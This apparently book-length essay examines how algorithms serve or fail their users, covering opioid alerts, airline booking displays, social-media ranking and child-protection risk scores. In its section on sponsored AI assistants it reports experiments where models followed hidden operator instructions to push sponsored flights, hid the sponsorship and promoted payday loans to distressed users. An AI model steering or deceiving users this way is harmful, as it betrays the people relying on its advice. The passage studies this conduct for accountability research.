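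Amsterdam piloted its algorithm from April to July 2023. Caseworkers checked the algorithm's labels, and the city planned to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for its residents. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Openresearch Amsterdam also says that the pilot gave positive results on the measures the city had chosen. Braun and colleagues, however, present the project as an example of how difficult it is to develop a fair algorithm.

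The city council had the final decision, and its concerns were much the same as those of the Participation Council. On Openresearch Amsterdam's account, the city ended Smart Check despite its good scores because elected politicians gave weight to things the scores left out. A person may object to the city running her personal data through a risk model however accurate the model is, and an evaluation of its accuracy would not record that objection.

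One can reasonably argue that the council was too cautious. Caseworkers still have to decide which applications to investigate, and they may be biased or inconsistent in ways that nobody has measured as carefully. De Koning had hoped that the algorithm would reduce such bias. If it did flag people more fairly than caseworkers, some applicants will face needless investigations because the city dropped it. But these mistakes are more tolerable than Michigan's, because a caseworker in Amsterdam who investigates the wrong person can close the file after a conversation, while an error in MiDAS's rules affected thousands of people before anyone at the agency had to read even one of their names.

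## Rankings and alerts built to serve their owner's sales

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free medical-records software. Drug companies provided some of its income by paying it to create alerts that appeared on screen while a doctor was seeing a patient. In 2016 it switched on alerts about pain that an opioid manufacturer had paid for and helped design. The two companies wanted the alerts to sell opioids, but the doctors reading them were looking for guidance on how to treat the patient.

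This is different from a mistaken objective, which the owner would want to change after learning how it affects the people who rely on it. Ofqual gained nothing by giving Maya an A instead of an A*. Practice Fusion knew what its alerts were for and had little reason to change them, because it was paid to put the manufacturer's interest ahead of the doctor's. Some cases are mixed, because insurers do have to pay next year's bills and Michigan's agency kept the penalties it imposed. Showing the owner the evidence may be enough to correct a mistaken objective, but when the objective serves the owner at the users' expense, the evidence has to reach the users, a competitor or a court.

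### Who wrote the pain alerts

The fullest account is the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled the case. The statement calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but when the department charged Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, it named Purdue as the company that had paid. OxyContin is an extended-release opioid, so each dose acts over many hours. Such drugs are highly addictive, and the approved label for the manufacturer's leading product reserved it for pain that needed daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment and that other treatments couldn't control.

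When Practice Fusion and the manufacturer began talking in autumn 2013, they discussed but didn't pursue software that would check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including any history of substance abuse. By March 2015 the manufacturer was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered it alerts aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for the manufacturer. Practice Fusion's sales director forecast that the alerts would bring in 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The director told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal because they would explain it to the client in person.

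Practice Fusion's clinical staff worked on the alerts with the manufacturer's director of electronic marketing. The marketing director and Practice Fusion's sales director, the only employee to earn a commission on the deal, then proposed edits that would make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016, for instance, the marketing director asked for a checkbox for recording that a doctor had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Within a week the draft listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

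In a March 2016 contract, the manufacturer agreed to pay $815,100 for the alerts and $144,600 for a study of past records. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the manufacturer's products. However, a summary of the first design call defined success as increased prescriptions for the manufacturer's drugs, with the word "appropriately" in capitals.

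### What the alerts left out

The first alert encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if a patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a treatment plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. The plan came with a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and referral to a specialist. One was opioid therapy, with extended-release drugs mentioned in brackets.

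Suppose a patient sprains an ankle in late June and rates the pain 5, then has toothache in August and rates it 4. The third alert appears, and the menu offers a drug meant for severe, continuous pain to someone who has had two minor complaints.

In mid-March 2016, almost four months before the alerts went live, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release drugs if they prescribed an opioid, and to consider extended-release ones only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guideline while they were designing the alerts, but the alerts applied none of these conditions. They did not account for whether the patient had ever taken an opioid or whether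 something milder would work.

The designers took the other treatments on the menu from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids to the list. The article warned that it was not meant as clinical instruction for treating chronic pain. The designers included none of the precautions it recommended, such as screening patients for addiction and checking prescription-monitoring records. Mann (2020) reported for NPR that, according to a federal prosecutor, the manufacturer had also rejected a plan to put addiction warnings in the alerts.

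The menu contained no false statements, and doctors could still choose physical therapy. The companies influenced them by deciding which facts would trigger a prompt. They used a pain score but not a history of addiction, which would often have been a reason not to prescribe.

### Whether prescribing changed

The alerts ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016, they had reached 97,000 healthcare providers. The next month, Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that it could see a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids.

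Its charts showed each type's share of prescriptions, which is poor evidence of extra prescriptions. If doctors go from writing 100 immediate-release and 20 extended-release prescriptions to 70 and 18, the extended-release share rises from 17 to 20 percent even though doctors are prescribing fewer of both. The charts also can't show what would have happened without the alerts.

The statement's other evidence is that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. A doctor who treats more patients in pain would tend to see more alerts and write more opioid prescriptions anyway. Practice Fusion accepted that the alerts had resulted in additional prescriptions, but the statement gives no controlled estimate of how many. The company could have produced one by switching the alerts on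 for a random half of its customers.

Even a small effect could have been worth the price to the manufacturer. The forecast of 2,777 extra patients is about one for every 35 providers the alerts had reached by November 2016. A doctor could hardly notice that in her practice, and might truthfully say that the alerts had never changed her mind.

Practice Fusion also reported in December that pain had fallen in only 39 percent of the patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of the five types of treatment it compared. These patients may have been worse off to begin with, so the figure doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well, but a company whose objective was to relieve pain would have wanted to find out whether they did. A lawyer for the manufacturer expressed reservations at the same meeting and considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years.

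Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. DocWire News puts the criminal part at just over $26 million and the civil part at about $118.6 million. Prosecutors charged the company with soliciting kickbacks and conspiring to do so, then deferred the prosecution on conditions. The Department of Justice called the case the first criminal action against a maker of health-records software. According to Mann, the settlement meant that none of the company's executives would be prosecuted. The Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* reports a later settlement of claims that the company had broken the conditions of the deferral.

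### Thirty minutes added to a rival's flight

American and United Airlines had steered travel agents in a similar way decades earlier. From the mid-1970s they supplied agents with terminals for looking up and booking flights. The Seventh Circuit reported in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985) that agencies with 43 percent of the trade by revenue used American's system, Sabre, and those with 27 percent used United's, Apollo. Both systems also listed other airlines' flights, because agents would have had little use for a system that didn't.

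The owners could favour their own flights by adding a penalty to everyone else's. In the court's hypothetical case, a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon, and the system adds 30 minutes to the departure time of any rival's flight when it sorts the list.

| Flight | Leaves | Minutes from noon | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 12:25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Frontier | 12:00 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

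The system lists the flight with the lowest total first, so United's flight appears above a Frontier flight that leaves at exactly the time the customer requested. Frontier would come first only if its flight were more than 30 minutes closer to noon than United's.

The screen still showed the true departure times, so the court thought that a moderately alert agent would not be fooled about which flight was more convenient. But many customers don't mind leaving 25 minutes later, and the agent is likely to offer whatever is at the top. The screen also held only eight flights, so a few such devices could push a better flight onto the next screen, which an agent in a hurry might never open.

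Owning a system was valuable, though it is hard to say how much of the value came from the ranking. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 1983 analysis for United that found the airline earned 13 percent more from an agent who used Apollo than it would have if the agent had used another airline's system. United argued that only about half of this was additional ticket sales, and that the rest was business it would have lost if a rival had supplied the agent. GAO thought the available data were too weak to determine the amount.

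The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned biased displays from November 1984. Its rules also required the owners to charge other airlines non-discriminatory booking fees and to share, at a reasonable price, the data their systems generated. An exception let the owners keep penalising certain foreign airlines, so the rules also served interests other than travellers'.

In 1988, GAO reported Transportation Department findings that owners kept earning substantial extra revenue after the ban. The department attributed this to a "halo effect", the goodwill that developed between an agent and the airline that supplied the terminal. Part of the 13 percent therefore probably never depended on flight order.

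### What Twitter's ranking chose

The ranking of posts on social media is harder to classify as a mistake or a service to its owner. Platforms commonly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply, repost or linger. Engagement is a fairly natural proxy for what users want to see. It is also close to what a platform sells to advertisers, who pay for people's attention, so an owner may be content with the proxy even when it doesn't match what users want.

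Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured where Twitter's ranking failed. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. They rated the emotions of each tweet's author and their own, and said whether they wanted to see other tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated whether the author was hostile to the other side.

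People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts may want an angry feed. Comparing the ranked list with recent tweets shows how much extra anger the ranking adds. The table gives the differences between the two lists in standard deviations, with a plus sign where the ranked list scored higher.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
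| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but for political tweets they preferred the unranked list. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking switched on, so the ranking was a success by the measure Twitter could see most easily.

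Stanford University (2026) reported a later study of X (formerly Twitter), which found that the platform was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people looking for content that fits their values but reacting to content that offends them. A furious reply counts as engagement, so the ranking shows the user more such posts.

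Ranking tweets by what users say they want may make them happier without making them better informed about people who disagree with them. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by these stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The test may understate what a platform could do with a larger supply, because the ranking had only about twenty tweets per person to draw on, half of them picked for engagement.

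The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show lasting changes in attitudes. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The gap between what users engage with and what they say they prefer is better established than any lasting political harm.

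An alternative ranking need not make the feed less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month field experiment covering about 20 million posts. One group's ranking gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to posts likely to be toxic. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. A platform's owner would also want to know whether they spent as much time there.

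### AI assistants with a sponsor

An AI assistant can replace the whole list with a single recommendation, so the user may never see what came second. Companies have started to sell advertising around these answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the main assistants, most advertising so far appears in clearly labelled units separate from the answer. Perplexity, an AI search service, says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

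In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the business running an assistant asks the model to help its sponsors. They repeated experiments by Wu and colleagues on twelve models, ten that anyone can download plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. The model played a travel-booking assistant. Its instructions, written by the operator and hidden from the user, mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another costing $500 to $700.

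The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The two OpenAI models averaged 53 percent. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The downloadable models brought up a sponsored alternative in 42 percent of cases, and in about 72 percent of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

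In their first attempt to measure that last figure, Maier and colleagues found that models concealed the sponsorship only 3 percent of the time. This was far too low because the AI model grading the answers had read the assistant's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and counted it as disclosure to the user.

The worst result involved a user in financial distress and a model with hidden instructions to promote payday lenders, whose small loans carry very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the others in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these answers by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so the totals include a few answers that mentioned a lender only to warn against it. They put that error at under 2 percent.

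These experiments show what a model will do when an operator asks, but not how often real operators ask, and no assistant on the market was running under those instructions. Still, the payday result is close to the worst possible on a test of whether a model would protect its user from its operator.

When the user booking flights first asked for a neutral comparison table, the downloadable models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and the OpenAI models' fell from 53 percent to zero. The table probably works because it puts two very different prices side by side. Maier and colleagues don't expect price comparison to protect the borrower, who has been offered a harmful product rather than an overpriced one.

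### Favouritism that nobody paid for

Assistants can also favour a company when no one has paid for the preference. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), researchers gave three models lists of ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product in each list had a real brand name, such as CeraVe for skincare, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A shopper might reasonably choose a familiar name to break a tie, but if assistants always do so, a new company with an equally good product would never be recommended.

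It is less clear whether assistants favour their own makers. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour, includes prompts asking which AI model is the most advanced. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company linked to whatever identity researchers gave them. Models told they were "Kingo", a fictional model, preferred its equally fictional developer. This looks more like general self-preference than a bias a company had built in. An operator could still use it, since giving an assistant a brand name may be enough to bias it.

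A more recent test found less self-favouring by AI models. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to judge a forecast about the future of AI after reading a post labelled with the name of an AI company. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not change their estimate when the label was OpenAI, and Google's Gemini showed the reverse of self-favouring. A model might pass this test and still prefer its maker's products, because a forecast is not a product recommendation.

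### The case for the owners

Doctors got Practice Fusion's software free, and most people pay nothing for social media, so somebody else has to pay for these tools. United and American argued that the profits from their reservation systems were a fair return on innovation. Boudreaux (1992), in *Beneficent Bias*, argued against any regulation of such systems. A travel agent with a biased screen could still book almost any flight, probably much faster than by telephone. Owners also have a reason to limit the bias, because users will leave a tool that gives bad enough advice.

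Events after 1984 partly support this. To comply with the rules, United and American set uniform booking fees, and some airlines' fees more than tripled, though others' fell. The ban had cut one source of the owners' income, and they may have been looking for another. GAO concluded that both airlines had significant market power, but left it to the Transportation Department to determine whether that power had made the fees too high. An agent who wanted to leave early had to pay 80 percent of the fees remaining on the contract, so the threat of losing users was weak.

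The argument that users are still better off also depends on how much the bias harms them. In the Mumbai test, the sponsored flight cost about $750 more, using the midpoint of each price range. A traveller who always followed the average downloadable model would overpay by about $350 a trip on average (0.469 × $750). Few people would pay that for help choosing between two flights. By contrast, a traveller who takes a flight 25 minutes later than she asked for, at the same fare, loses almost nothing.

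The defence fails for Practice Fusion, because the doctor received the free software while the patient bore the risk of addiction. The company could also have earned money from drug makers without biasing medical advice. In April 2014 an employee was warned in an internal email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not. A banner would presumably have sold for less, but doctors would have recognised it as an advertisement.

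### What disclosure can reveal

The Transportation Department ended the rules on reservation systems in 2004, after twenty years. Current US rules allow a flight-search site to favour particular airlines if it discloses this. The eCFR's *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays* requires a notice at the top of each set of results stating that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines get preferential treatment.

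In the Denver example, such a notice would give the agent reason to look further down the list, but it wouldn't show her that Frontier's flight should have been first. The older rules eventually required a system's owner to give anyone who asked the criteria used to order the flights and the weight of each, which would have exposed a 30-minute penalty at once.

A language model has no comparable list of weights for a reader to check. Its operator could publish the hidden instructions, which would have revealed the sponsors in the Mumbai test. But an operator can also steer a user without changing the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used simulated shoppers to test an assistant that favoured a product only through its choice of questions.

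Suppose a sponsored laptop has a 14-hour battery and weighs 2.4 kilograms, while a rival has a 9-hour battery and weighs 1.1 kilograms. Sana travels every week and cares most about weight. The assistant asks how long she needs the battery to last, and she truthfully answers that longer is better. It never asks about weight. A separate program that has no information about the sponsor then recommends the sponsored laptop because it best matches Sana's answer. The site could truthfully say that nobody had paid for a place in the ranking.

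Disclosure also does little for people who never see it. A label reading "paid for by an opioid manufacturer" would probably have led many doctors to ignore the pain alerts, but patients would still have depended on how their own doctor reacted to it. In the brand-name tests, the models favored the familiar product without any payment, so there was nothing of that kind to disclose.

Outsiders can learn more by changing one thing and watching the result. If an assistant recommends a different flight when a tester swaps the sponsors' names but keeps the fares and times the same, the sponsorship caused the change. The tester needs access to the assistant that people use, which may behave differently from the version that companies offer to software developers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, examines whether researchers and regulators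 can rely on the developer version. If they can't, an assistant could pass every test run on that version and still steer the people who shop with it.

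## Child-protection calls: staff who could overrule the score

Doctors could ignore Practice Fusion's opioid alerts, but the alerts gave them little help in judging whether they should. Staff who screen calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are in a better position to disagree with an algorithm. They have the family's risk score, the caller's account and the records behind the score, and they usually make the final decision.

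Staff either "screen in" a call, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screen it out. They must screen in allegations of bodily injury or sexual abuse. For less specific worries about a child's care, Pennsylvania law lets the county dismiss the report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A wrong dismissal can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can frighten an innocent family.

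### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the first version used more than 100 facts about each child to produce two scores from 1 to 20. One estimated the risk that the child would be placed outside the home within two years if staff screened the call in, and the other the risk that somebody would report the child again within two years if staff screened it out. Staff saw only the highest score for any child on the call.

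The county later judged that a second report was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, according to its description of the revised method, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). By 2024 the county described the target as a safety problem so serious that a judge orders the child's removal within two years.

Removal is a proxy for harm, although the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A child can suffer for years without anyone finding out. Removal also depends partly on the decision the score is meant to inform, because a family that nobody investigates is unlikely to lose a child to foster care, even if the child is being harmed. Re-arrest has a similar problem as a measure of re-offending.

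As with the hospital care programmes, a high score doesn't mean help would make a difference. A child with a long family history may already have a social worker who visits every week.

### When the computer showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some of the facts the model used. The model could therefore score a parent with a long history of contact with the agency as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores as readily as right ones. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff had seen. The scores staff had seen were usually correct or close.

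The study covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, excluding those that staff had to screen in and those about families with open investigations. Staff screened in about 45 percent of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but afterward they screened in more of the families with high scores. The tool labels a call a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's removal score is 18 or more, although staff can override the label with a supervisor's approval. Among calls that should have had this label, the share that staff screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

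The next table shows what happened when staff saw a score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Calls screened in | Investigated calls accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If staff had followed the score on the screen, they would have screened in the same share of both groups. They noticed many of the families whose risk the score understated, and the investigators who visited these families often agreed that they needed services.

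Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families with correct ones. They screened in 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The lower rate suggests that they detected some of the errors, but most of the wrongly labelled families still got a visit.

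This test favoured the staff because they could still look up the missing history in the records system. It shows that people can compensate when a computer loses information they still have, but not that they can improve on a correctly calculated score. The services figure is not fully independent evidence, since an agency may consider the same history when deciding whether to help a family.

Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The score itself therefore seems to have had little effect on these calls, so it is hard to explain why staff screened in more of them after they began using the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool. It may have worked partly by making staff examine family histories more carefully, and a later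 trial in Colorado gives this explanation some support.

### Staff decisions and racial disparity

The county's model can give Black children higher scores on average without using race, because it uses records of families' past contact with public agencies. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with the outcomes of following the score alone. The county then sent them corrected data, partly because the old identification numbers had sometimes mixed up one child with another. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the study with the corrected data.

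The corrected figures give the share of children screened in on calls where staff had a choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, after the tool arrived | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap in the staff's decisions was less than half as large as the gap the score alone would have produced. But it was almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so staff mostly kept the gap from widening rather than narrowing it.

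The comparison slightly favors the staff, because the score-only rule would have investigated about 59 percent of these Black and white children, compared with about 47 percent for the staff, and investigating more families can by itself widen the gap. But the gap would still be wider than the staff's under a much stricter rule that investigated only the calls labelled mandatory. That rule would cover 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

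None of these figures shows how large the gap should be. That depends on how many children in each group were at risk of harm that an investigation could prevent, which removal records don't measure.

After the correction, the finding that the score alone was more accurate than the staff no longer held. Measured against the outcomes the tool predicts, the score was originally right for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and the staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

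They also doubt that the comparison is fair, calling it "evaluating a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing". As in the bail studies, the measure covers only part of what staff are trying to achieve. A worker who sends an investigator because a caller saw a toddler alone in the street isn't predicting that a judge will remove the child.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Those studies could not show whether giving staff a score made children any safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in one of Colorado's largest counties, using a tool that, like Allegheny's, predicts removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the family's past contact with child protection, and it doesn't use the new allegation.

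Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss recent calls. One member usually looks up records while another takes notes, and the team must agree on a decision. They screen in about 30 percent of calls. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly decided whether each household's score would be available, and normally kept that assignment if somebody reported the family again. Staff could ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

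Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm, so the result did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer injury-related admissions, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

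This evidence is encouraging, but the result is only narrowly statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the six changes was significant on its own. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index that combines them. They found no clear change in removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large one. An evaluation that measured only removals, the tool's own target, would therefore have found no benefit.

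Staff with the tool seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Investigators who visited the homes found injuries to about 11 percent of the children, compared with 6 percent without the tool. Children whom staff screened out with the tool also had somewhat less harm in their later hospital records, although that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

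The team notes suggest how this happened. With the tool, staff were slightly more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But seeing any number may have reminded staff to consider the family's history, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the information in the score.

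Staff also had good reasons not to visit every child with a high score. Agency workers had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so visiting them again might have achieved little. The law could prevent an investigation if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

The county could not legally test whether letting the score decide would have worked better, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Outcomes are known for children where the staff's decision matched the rule. For children whom staff investigated but who fell outside the rule, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would do no harm, which favours the rule. For children who would be investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

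With realistic benefits, staff using the tool still did better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. There is firmer evidence that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the tool.

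A requirement to investigate only the highest scores might have been useful before staff had the tool. Among children who scored 20 but were screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, and only about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.07 for the reduction). Showing staff the score and leaving the decision to them may therefore have achieved most of the benefit of such a requirement.

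The county was mostly white, and only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the tool would change racial disparities in a county like Allegheny. Teams in the trial also discussed each call together, and a lone worker answering calls might use a score differently from a team that has to agree.

### What a person can know that a model doesn't

Suppose two children in the Colorado county have the same family history and both score 12. Leo's teacher reports that he came to school with a fresh burn and is afraid to go home. Ella's neighbour complains that the garden is full of rubbish. The model has no information about either call, so it can't distinguish the children, and training it on more of the same records would not help. A social worker can tell them apart within a minute. Every call contains an account that the model can't use, so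 this isn't a rare exception like Meehl's broken leg.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test whether people add information of this kind. The method starts with a family of models that an organisation could realistically use, such as all simple decision trees, and sorts cases into groups within which none of those models can usefully predict the outcome. Let X be the information about a case, Y its outcome and α a small number. A group is *indistinguishable* if the covariance between f(X) and Y within it is between −α and α for every model f in the family. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

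The researchers then check whether an expert's prediction, Ŷ, still tracks the outcome inside the group. If it does, a straight-line formula based on the expert's prediction will improve on every model in the family. Using average squared error, their theorem states that

error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model + 2α

Suppose no available model can distinguish between 100 calls, 20 of which involve serious harm. With α at zero, a model's best prediction is a 20 percent chance of harm for each call, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. Staff who have read the callers' accounts pick out 25 calls, and 15 of those involve harm. Predicting 60 percent for these calls and about 7 percent for the rest reduces the error to about 0.107. The covariance between the staff's picks and serious harm is 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.10, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at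 least 0.04. The actual improvement is about 0.053.

If staff had picked 25 calls at random, about five would have involved harm. The covariance would then be zero, and the formula would give their opinion no weight.

An expert can therefore be less accurate than a model on average and still improve its predictions. Alur and colleagues tested this on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gut bleeding. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates each patient's risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure or died within 30 days, and a discharge as incorrect if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

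The doctors were right about only 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right about 79 percent. But that rule would have sent home 27 percent of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1 percent. Accuracy counts the two kinds of error equally, but the doctors considered a missed emergency much worse than a wasted bed, so they admitted many people unnecessarily.

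Alur and colleagues then sorted patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions were still related to patients' outcomes within the groups. This is good evidence that the doctors added something these models lacked. But averaged over all the patients, using the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

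The doctors' judgement was most useful in one of the seven groups. If the hospitals had consulted them only for that group and automated the other 86 percent of decisions, they would have admitted 53.6 percent of the patients who didn't need care, down from 77.0 percent. But this policy would have missed 2.6 percent of the patients who did need care, more than the 1 percent that clinical guidelines allow an automated rule to miss.

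The test can't show that a more complex model would also have missed what the doctors noticed. The doctors may have seen something when examining the patient that the nine facts left out, or combined those facts in a way that a simple tree can't. The method also assumes that a prediction doesn't change the outcome, so it is hard to apply directly to child protection, where staff investigate a family partly to prevent the harm they fear.

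### When a right to overrule is worth little

Staff may defer to a model even when they have information it doesn't include. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. People may act on a false alarm without checking it, or overlook a danger because the system didn't flag it, as pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes do. Studies suggest that complex tasks and time pressure make this worse, and staff screening abuse reports often have only minutes to make a difficult decision.

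The Allegheny staff mostly avoided this when a score was too low, but they had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Someone who has seen a score with every call since her first day may have had little practice judging a family's history without one, which would make her less likely to notice if the database started returning zeros again.

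Staff can also pay too little attention to a score. Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. That is a fair criticism of such tools, but a caseworker can make it just as easily when she is wrong to disagree. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did no better than chance, and transcripts alone can't show whether caseworkers do better.

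Letting staff overrule an algorithm also raises the question of whose aims should prevail. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, point out that the officials who choose an algorithm may have different aims from the staff who apply it. Their example is a service that recommends training for unemployed people. Suppose the government wants more places to go to parents returning to work, but a caseworker prefers applicants who are likely to find a job quickly. If she can change any recommendation, the government no longer controls which aim the service pursues. Even if she can change only a few, the government may choose the wrong algorithm unless it accounts for her changes in advance.

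This doesn't show that the caseworker should have less freedom. She may be correcting an objective that officials chose badly, or replacing a democratic decision with her own preference, and officials can't tell which from the number of overrides. They can at least tell staff what the programme is for, so that those who override a recommendation know which aim they should serve.

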